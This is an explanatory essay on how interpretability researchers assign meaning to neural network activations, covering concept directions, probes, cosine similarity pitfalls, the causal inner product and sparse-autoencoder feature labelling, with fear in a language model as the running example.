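# How researchers infer meaning from the internal states of neural networks

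## What is inside a network, and what is claimed when a state is given a meaning?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. An automatic training process sets the constants used in these operations. The network's internal states are the lists of numbers it computes between the input and the output, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean. Typically, a researcher records them while a language model processes a text, compares them with numbers from other texts, and concludes that the model is representing France, or a rhyme, or fear.

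Fear is a good running example because there is a prominent recent claim about it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states corresponding to 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. In one test prompt, a user reports that someone is trying to break into their apartment and that their phone is almost dead. Although the prompt contains no word for fear, the model's state just before its answer pointed comparatively strongly along a direction the researchers had labelled "afraid". What can be concluded from this depends on what such a state consists of and on which of several different claims is being made.

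### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. Given the sentence "Someone is breaking into my apartment", the model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers (a vector) for each one. At this stage "breaking" has the same vector whether the text is about a burglary or breaking news.

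The vectors then pass through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from and writing to the residual stream, a running vector at every token position. A layer reads by multiplying the vector by a table of weights, and writes by adding its result back in. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, which is how the vector at "apartment" comes to carry information about breaking in. A position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by weights to produce a larger set of numbers, called neurons (typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions), applies a simple non-linear function to each, such as setting negative values to zero,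 and then multiplies by more weights to return to the original size.

Since every layer only adds to the stream, the state after layer $\ell$ is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer have added. The list $h_\ell$ at one position is called an activation, and it has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a prompt of thirty tokens produces nearly three thousand such lists. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so information can remain in the stream long after the network has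 stopped using it.

The last step turns the final activation into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model holds one vector for each token and computes the token's score by taking the dot product of that vector with the activation, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

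Individual entries of the residual stream are poor places to look for fear. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate every weight table that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour at all. Every entry would then hold a different number, so no particular entry has special standing. A rotation preserves the length of each vector and the angles between vectors, which is one reason researchers look for concepts as directions.

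### Concepts as directions

There is older evidence for directions too. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from results like this one and propose that networks generally encode features as directions. (A feature, in this literature, is a neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit of interpretation.) The general idea goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and in symbols it is short:

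$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is the direction for one concept, and each $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that concept in the present input. On this picture, the activation at the end of the break-in sentence is a mixture of different amounts of burglary, home, first-person speaker and fear. Fear is then easy to measure, because the dot product of the activation with the fear direction (scaled to length one) is approximately the amount of fear in the mixture. It is also easy to increase, by adding more of the fear direction to the activation.

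Networks may represent concepts as directions because most of what they compute is multiplication by weight tables. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas decoding a non-linear code would take several layers. Training may also favour directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show in a simplified mathematical model of text that learning to predict the next token, together with the biases of the usual training method, promotes linear representations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) lists colour, sentiment, space and time among the concepts for which researchers have reported this kind of geometric structure.

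The hypothesis treats only the step from features to activation as a plain sum. The route from text to features may be much more complicated, so the hypothesis does not imply that a linear formula could detect a frightening situation from a string of words. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak one, on which some are. They cite a good deal of evidence against the strong version and treat the idea as a useful approximation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing concepts from reading them, since a network might add its concepts up linearly and still require a non-linear step to recover one of them. An activation may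 therefore represent fear even if a linear method does not find it.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably deals with many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a network can still store exponentially many features even if the next layer must read every one linearly.

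Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had only two dimensions to represent five features. When all five were present most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon also shows a drawback of superposition. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. When one feature is fully on, a dot product with its neighbour's direction therefore gives about 0.31, even though the neighbour is absent. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can tolerate it if features seldom occur together, and non-linear steps can filter out small values, but anyone reading the activation from outside must also account for it. A modest positive reading on the fear direction might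 come from fear, or from burglary, darkness and a dozen other features whose directions partly align with it. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in full-size language models, and researchers also dispute whether it explains why single neurons are hard to read.

### Four claims that one sentence can make

The methods described from here on rely mainly on two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input from activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, with $w$ and $b$ learned from labelled texts, such as frightened and calm ones. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running to see what happens to the output.

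If a researcher writes that a certain state "means fear", the least this can mean is that fear is decodable, so that an outsider given the activation can tell frightened texts from calm ones better than chance. This is a fairly undemanding claim, because the text already contains the information and any state that preserves enough of the text will pass. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, that shows refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the model represents or computes it there.

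A stronger claim is that the state responds to fear itself, and not to something that often accompanies fear, such as a night-time setting. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple arithmetic to show why accuracy cannot establish this. Let $T$ be 1 if a text involves fear and 0 if not, and let $N$ be 1 if the scene is at night and 0 if not. The scores $s_1 = T$ and $s_2 = T + 0.5N$ both sort the texts perfectly, since $s_2$ gives frightening texts 1 or 1.5 and the rest 0 or 0.5. But moving a burglary from midnight to noon lowers only $s_2$. Klein found the same problem in real probes trained to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', on data in which gender and occupation mostly went together. Among 65 probes of practically equal accuracy, changing only the subject's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two professions, depending on the probe.

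"Fear itself" is also ambiguous. It could mean the user's fear, the fear of a character in a story, or the fear that would suit the assistant's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, and do not by themselves provide a lasting record of any one person's feelings.

Third, the researcher may be claiming that the model uses the state, so that its answer to the break-in prompt would have been different without it. This is a claim about the model's own computation, and decodability is weak evidence for it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in networks that count the objects in a picture. At some positions in the last layer, a probe could read the count very well, yet swapping in the activations from another picture no longer affected the answer. In the middle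 layers, swaps changed the answer at positions where probes recovered little. The four claims get more demanding, but a later one does not always imply the earlier ones, because a model can depend on a state that a probe reads badly.

"Uses" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what it does. Suppose adding the "afraid" vector makes replies sound more alarmed. That change would fit two explanations. The vector may summarise how dangerous the situation is, with later layers acting on that summary. Or it may just make words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely, and the vector does favour those words when Sofroniew and colleagues apply the model's final scoring step to it directly.

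The most ambitious claim is that the state represents fear, meaning that it stands for fear and can be mistaken about it. If the break-in message turns out to be a line from a comedy script and the state still reads high, the state is mistaken if it represents fear, but not if it merely correlates with talk of burglars. What else representation requires is a philosophical question, and *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that neuroscience, computer science and philosophy have no common answer to it, so two researchers could agree about every measurement of the "afraid" vector and still disagree about whether it represents anything.

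### Which evidence bears on which claim

The evidence for decodability is a probe's accuracy on texts it did not train on, compared with a baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the original probe's. If a probe for fear scores 95% and the one trained on random labels scores 90%, most of the fear probe's accuracy is due to its flexibility.

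Researchers can edit inputs to test whether a state tracks fear or something that often occurs with fear. One kind of edit changes what occurs with the fear but not the fear itself, as with the burglary at noon, and the reading should not change if the state tracks fear. The other kind changes the fear while keeping nearly all the wording the same. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain. They varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous, and the readings on their emotion vectors changed with the dose. Probes can fail this test badly. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to read from a robot-control model how much of its task remained. The probe explained 95% of the variation, but its reading hardly changed when they changed the object named in the instruction,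 probably because it relied on the camera images alone.

Showing that a model uses a component of its internal state requires intervening on that component. Researchers can remove the fear component from the activation and check whether the reply to the break-in prompt becomes less urgent, or add that component to a prompt about a quiet evening and check whether emergency advice appears. A clear effect shows that the component matters on the prompts tested, but Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that it is the mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. A null result is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in a second place. To find out what the component does, Hu and colleagues want researchers to predict, before intervening, where an effect should appear and what should stay the same.

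No single experiment of this sort decides whether the state represents fear. Evidence of tracking and use supports the claim that it does. Cases of error would also support it, for instance if the model treated the comedy script as an emergency because the state was high, and stopped doing so once the researcher turned the state down. Even then, the researcher has to say which definition of representation the result is meant to satisfy.

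## How does closeness to known activations give a new one a meaning?

No part of a network is labeled "afraid", so researchers construct a direction for fear from examples whose meaning they think they know. They then label a new activation "afraid" if it lies close to that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues made their emotion vectors in broadly this way, and other groups have done the same for truth and refusal.

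### Building a concept vector

Researchers start with two sets of texts, one that contains the concept and one for comparison. For fear, they could compare frightening stories with random web pages, stories about other emotions, or the same stories without the danger. The choice matters because the vector will capture whatever separates the two sets. If the comparison set is random web pages, the vector will capture fiction as well as fear.

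The researcher runs each text through the model and records the activation at one chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over the text. With $n$ frightening texts and $m$ comparison texts, the averages and the concept vector are

$$\mu_F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \mu_R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad v = \mu_F - \mu_R$$

This is the difference-of-means method. If the texts come in pairs that differ only in the concept, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. The pairs are still useful for checking how well that vector represents them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does this by taking the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. If these cosines are low, the average is a poor summary of the individual pairs, and the concept may have no single direction.

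Some directions carry information that the researcher wants out of the way, such as the length of the text. If $u$ is one of these nuisance directions, scaled to length one, the following step removes it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

It also removes any fear that happened to lie along $u$, so it has a cost.

To read a new activation $h$, the researcher subtracts the reference mean $\mu_R$ and compares the result with $v$, using either the projection or the cosine similarity:

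$$\text{projection} = \frac{(h-\mu_R)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{(h-\mu_R)\cdot v}{\lVert h-\mu_R\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The last step is to choose a threshold above which the reading counts as fear, preferably with labelled texts that weren't used to build the vector.

### An example with three numbers

Suppose that an activation has only three entries. The fear examples average (5, 4, 1) and all examples together average (5, 1, 1), so with the overall average as the reference, the concept vector is (0, 3, 0). Two new texts then produce these readings:

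| | Frightening text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (6, 3, 1) | (6, 0, 1) |
| Raw cosine with the fear average | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Activation minus the overall mean | (1, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Cosine with the concept vector | 0.89 | −0.71 |
| Projection on the concept vector | 2 | −1 |

The raw cosines rank the two texts correctly, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate them. But a reader could take 0.79 to mean that the text is fairly frightening, when it has less fear than average. Nearly all of the 0.79 comes from the first entry, which is large in every text. If the researcher also removes the first entry as a nuisance direction, the cosines become exactly 1 and −1.

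Cosine does not depend on length. In an example from *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026), the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, which stays the same when the second vector is made five times as long. This can be an advantage. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) prefers angles to distances because the residual stream tends to get longer from layer to layer, and because distance mixes up which concept is present with how strongly. The drawback is that a text with activation (5, 1.1, 1), which is almost exactly average, has a cosine of 1 with the fear vector. Its projection is only 0.1, so projection is the better measure of how much fear there is.

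### Probes, concept activation vectors and neighbours

A linear probe also gives a direction, namely its weights $w$, but training chooses them to separate the two groups of texts as well as possible. This is not the same aim as describing how the groups differ. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a textbook formula for the direction with the largest gap between two groups relative to the spread within them:

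$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the groups, a table of how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose the groups differ by (0, 3, 0), and the first two entries rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to fear, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The formula gives (−3, 6, 0). The groups do not differ in the first entry, but the probe gives it a negative weight because subtracting it cancels some of the noise in the second. This increases the gap between the groups from 3 to about 4.2 standard deviations.

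So the probe is the better detector but the worse description. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the related point that the two are different types of object. A difference of means is a displacement between activations, while a probe's weights are used to score activations. If someone changes the units of one axis so that its values become ten times as large, the displacement's entry on that axis grows tenfold, and the probe's weight must shrink tenfold to keep the scores the same. The cosine between the displacement and the weights therefore depends on the units, even though both are lists of the same length. Plain cosine can be a poor guide even between two probes. Ying and colleagues found that in one set of tasks it explained only 6% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the new data explained 94%.

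The concept activation vector (CAV) is a probe direction with a particular use. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used it to test the predictions of neural networks. To make a CAV for stripes, a researcher trains a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped images from those of random images, and keeps its direction $v$. The researcher then asks whether a small step towards stripes would raise the network's score for a class, such as zebra:

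$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g\big(f(x) + \epsilon v\big) - g\big(f(x)\big)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, and $g$ turns an activation into the score for zebra. The usual summary, the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra images for which $S$ is positive. CAVs therefore measure the sensitivity of an output rather than the content of one activation, which a projection measures.

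Because a CAV comes from a classifier, it can tilt away from the concept like the probe above. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows in controlled image experiments that tilted vectors can produce arbitrary TCAV scores, and recommends vectors that describe how activations change when the concept is present. A CAV also depends on which images the researcher happened to sample, so *α-TCAV* (2026) treats it as a random quantity, and shows that counting each $S$ only as positive or not can make the score vary a lot.

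Researchers can also label a new activation by its nearest neighbours, which doesn't require a direction. They keep all the labelled activations, find the few closest to the new one, and take their most common label. This can work even when the activations for frightening texts form several separate clusters and their average lies in none of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used the same idea to make a map. It arranged a million activations from an image classifier so that similar ones lay together, averaged those in each cell of a grid, and drew a picture for each average. Neighbouring activations don't always represent things a person would group together. For example, the map helps explain why adding a picture of a baseball to an image can change that classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

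### The inference and its premises

Whichever method a researcher uses, the argument is the same: this activation is near A, A means fear, so this activation means fear. As it stands the conclusion does not follow. It needs several further premises:

- The examples behind A have fear in common, and nothing else that the comparison texts lack.
- Activations that are close on the chosen measure are also alike in what they encode.
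- The direction means the same at the new layer, position and kind of text as it did in the examples.
- The activation is closer to A than activations without fear usually are, and no better label is missing from the list.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, would require more before saying the network has learned anything. The readout should be simple, since a complicated one could compute the answer itself, and an equally simple readout should fail on the raw input. They give the example of word co-occurrence counts, which already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital.

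Researchers seldom test whether a vector keeps its meaning across layers. They can easily apply a vector from one layer at another because both layers' activations have the same number of entries, but *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers.

### Concepts that occur together

A concept vector for fear can pick up night-time settings as well as fear, just as a probe can. Suppose the third entry in the small example records darkness, and the fear examples average (5, 4, 3) while the overall average stays at (5, 1, 1). The concept vector is now (0, 3, 2). A peaceful night scene with activation (5, 1, 4) becomes (0, 0, 3) after subtracting the overall average, and its cosine with the concept vector is 0.55 even though the scene contains no fear.

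Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that if French texts are disproportionately about men, a probe for French could pick up gender too. They avoid this by building each vector from pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this pair also differs in its first letter and in its place in a deck of cards. Averaging over many pairs should remove most of these accidental differences. It is harder to apply the method to concepts that lack suitable pairs of single tokens, such as truthfulness, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also notes.

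### When a few entries decide the cosine

Activations are anisotropic if randomly chosen pairs have a high average cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this in four early transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so by that measure almost any two words would seem to mean the same thing.

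The cosine is a sum with one term per entry, so it is possible to see where the similarity comes from:

$$\cos(a,b) = \sum_i \frac{a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

In that XLNet layer, one of the 768 entries accounted for more than 99% of the average. In the final layer, the entry that contributed most had a mean of 180, while the other entries averaged about −0.08.

Subtracting the mean corrects a constant offset, but it does not help if an entry also varies enormously from token to token. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted a single entry from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones, so a different set of tokens counted as similar. The entries that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. They correlated with a token's position and with punctuation, so two activations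 could be close because both came from the start of a text. Subtracting each entry's mean and then dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

Those models are small and old, and the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. Researchers do still correct for the problem. Whitening is a stronger correction that also takes account of entries that vary together:

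$$\cos_w(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma^{-1} b}}$$

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes it separately at each layer, estimating $\Sigma$ from 600 prompts and adding a small constant so that the inverse exists. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 600 activations leave most directions without any data, and the added constant alone sets the weight of those directions.

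The choice between angle and distance also matters. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, average cosines and distances to the nearest neighbour change very differently from layer to layer.

### Rescaled axes and the causal inner product

A more basic reason to doubt the cosine is that it can change even when the model's outputs don't. Because a language model scores tokens by dot products, someone could double one entry in every token vector and halve the same entry in every final activation without changing any score, but the cosines between activations would change. In the small example, making the first entry ten times as large turns the frightening text's activation from (1, 2, 0) into (10, 2, 0) and lowers its cosine with the fear vector from 0.89 to 0.20. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural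 Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that a reversible linear change keeps the information but can alter the cosine.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved that in some simple linear models this freedom makes cosine similarities arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, which disappears if training keeps every vector at length one. That seems right for models trained to produce comparable vectors, but predicting the next token does not directly require meaningful angles between activations.

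How much activations can change without affecting the output also depends on where in the model one reads them. Attention compares "query" and "key" vectors by dot product, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* shows that one can stretch these vectors without changing the output. The cosine between two keys is therefore not determined by what the model computes. This stretching does not change the residual stream.

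Park, Choe and Veitch proposed to settle the matter by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of gender and language. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which separable concepts are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French tells you almost nothing about its gender. With $\gamma$ for a token's vector, and $\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\gamma_Z$ for the directions of concepts $W$ and $Z$, this leads to

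$$\langle \bar\gamma_W, \bar\gamma_Z \rangle_C = \bar\gamma_W^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma_Z$$

This is whitening again, with the covariance computed over the vocabulary. The assumption allows a family of such products, and the authors say they have no principle for choosing this one.

They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the word pairs for each concept lined up with a common direction. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary dot product also worked to some extent in LLaMA-2, which surprised them, though the causal product was clearly better. In another model, Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product failed. The causal product also converts a direction for reading a concept into one for changing it. Adding the converted gender vector after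 "Long live the" made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but did not change the likelihood of "King" relative to "king". The paper covers only the final layer, while most concept vectors come from intermediate layers.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts that have no natural opposite, such as being an animal. Golechha and colleagues then repeated the analysis on material for which it should have failed. Joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposites. Categories made of random objects also came out perpendicular, as did the concepts in a random, untrained set of token vectors. This happens because random directions in many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and whitening pushes vectors further apart. In $n$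 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

I think this removes most of the evidential value of perpendicularity.

The "Long live the" result is unaffected, because random directions would not produce it. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages are largely separable under the causal inner product in three models. That finding is weak evidence until it gets the same comparison with random directions.

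In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) carried concept vectors from one language to another in 17 models, with and without the causal correction. The corrected version beat the uncorrected one 50.3% of the time. A fake correction, which stretched by the same amounts but in random directions, beat the uncorrected version 51.0% of the time. For this task, at least, the directions the theory picks out made no measurable difference.

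Some of the original researchers have since dropped the idea that one fixed inner product is enough. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that two final activations are close if they lead to similar output probabilities, and that straight lines between activations do not reflect this closeness. Halfway between an activation that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", the model favours words that would fit both contexts, such as "the" and "called", instead of splitting its probability between the two cities. The results apply directly only to the final scoring step, so the middle layers still have no agreed measure of closeness.

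### When no listed concept fits

Even with a perfect measure, the list of labels may be too short. Suppose a researcher has vectors for fear, (0, 3, 0), and calm, (0, −3, 0), and a text about tax forms produces the activation (8, 1.5, 1). Subtracting the overall mean gives (3, 0.5, 0), which has a cosine of 0.16 with fear and −0.16 with calm. A rule that reports the nearest label would label this activation "fear". A longer list does not solve the problem, because some label is always nearest, and adding more labels raises the best score expected by chance. Activation atlases have a similar limit, because they show only the kinds of activation that occur in the sampled images.

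A threshold helps as long as the method allows "none of these" as an answer and the researcher sets the threshold using texts with none of the listed concepts. Frightening and calm stories alone don't show how a tax form would score. A threshold helps less when a missing concept overlaps a listed one. If urgency lies partly along the fear direction, a cheerful message about a train leaving in two minutes may clear the threshold, and the researcher will only find out by collecting texts that are urgent but not frightening.

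## How do researchers name features that nobody labelled in advance?

A researcher who has vectors only for fear and calm can't use them to recognise a text about tax forms, because nobody collected examples of tax forms to make a vector for them. One solution is to find the directions first and name them afterwards. Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders for this, but in late 2026 they began to argue about whether the network's own neurons would work just as well.

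### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It trains on activations recorded from the model under study, with no labels attached. Given an activation $h$, an encoder computes a list $f$ with one number for each feature, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$:

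$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weight tables $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than $h$ has entries. The decoder is therefore a learned version of the sum in the linear representation hypothesis, with room for superposition. Training tries to minimise

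$$L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second term penalizes every active feature, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The columns of $W_d$ must stay at length one, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the numbers in $f$ tiny and the columns long. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest few entries of $f$.

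A rule like this is necessary because, with more directions than dimensions, there are many ways to write the same activation. In the toy network that arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, one feature fully on produces the same activation as its two neighbours both on at a strength of 1.62. Either version gives a perfect reconstruction, but the total strength is 1 for the single feature and 3.24 for the pair, so the penalty on total strength favours the single feature. If the two neighbours really were on, the autoencoder would get it wrong. The penalty also shrinks the estimated strengths a little. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a lone feature whose true strength is 1 comes out at 0.95.

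*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method can extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production-scale language model. But the autoencoders' reconstructions of the model's activations were still poor at that time. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the best autoencoder's reconstruction usually reduced the model's next-token predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is an extrapolation and is two years old, but it implies that the autoencoders were missing things the model needed, and researchers can't label features that the autoencoder never found.

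### From a numbered direction to a label

The formula for the loss contains nothing about meaning, so a trained autoencoder yields only numbered directions. Whether they reflect anything the network has learned is a separate question, which calls for a comparison with randomised networks. To name the directions, researchers generally follow a procedure that OpenAI published in 2023 for single neurons:

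1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Pick out the passages where it is most active, perhaps twenty of them.
3. Show some of these to a language model (or a person), along with the activation at each token, and ask for a short label.
4. Give the label and some new passages to a language model that can't see the activations, and ask it to predict them.

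The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Suppose a feature's activations on the five words of "the burglar broke the window" are 0, 8, 6, 0 and 1, and a model given the label "danger" predicts 0, 9, 7, 0 and 5. The correlation is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1.

A model can get a good score with much less knowledge. Suppose a feature has activations of 8, 2, 6 and 4 on four tokens from passages full of numbers, and 0 on four tokens of random text. A model given the label "numbers" might predict 5 for each of the first four tokens and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.85, although the label doesn't explain why the feature is at 8 on one token and 2 on the next. Computing the correlation separately within each kind of passage would expose the problem.

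### High-scoring labels that are wrong

Looking only at the strongest activations can hide most of what a feature does. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on passages about burglaries and 3 on passages about urgent deadlines. The top twenty passages will all be about burglaries, and a label based on them will score well when tested on other burglary passages. But if deadline passages are ten times as common, they account for three quarters of the feature's total activation. Someone who sees an activation of 3 and looks up the label will usually conclude, wrongly, that the passage is about a burglary.

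The label also depends on which texts the researcher searched. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this among the reasons the field moved away from neurons, and credit the observation to a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. If a feature responds to both burglaries and storms, a researcher searching crime reports will label it "burglary", while one searching weather reports will label it "storm". Testing the label on unseen passages doesn't help if they come from the same collection. This matters for safety work because a label based on ordinary text hasn't been tested in unexpected situations. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that an early aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations, including ones unlike the training data.

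Even a perfect description of when a feature is active leaves out how the feature affects the output. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic label, which describes when the neuron activates, does not mention John. Someone judging the neuron by those two prompts, one about hacking and one about scripture, might well conclude that it has two unrelated functions.

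### The case for single neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence that made neurons look hopeless as units of interpretation. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. OpenAI's labelling project, started by Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

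The most famous tangled neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, "cats and cars" was a bad label. An easy test is to show the network a V on a plain background, which should activate the neuron, and a car photographed with no V in view, which should not.

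Another classic example was a car feature that seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, took this to mean the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads the combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second case.

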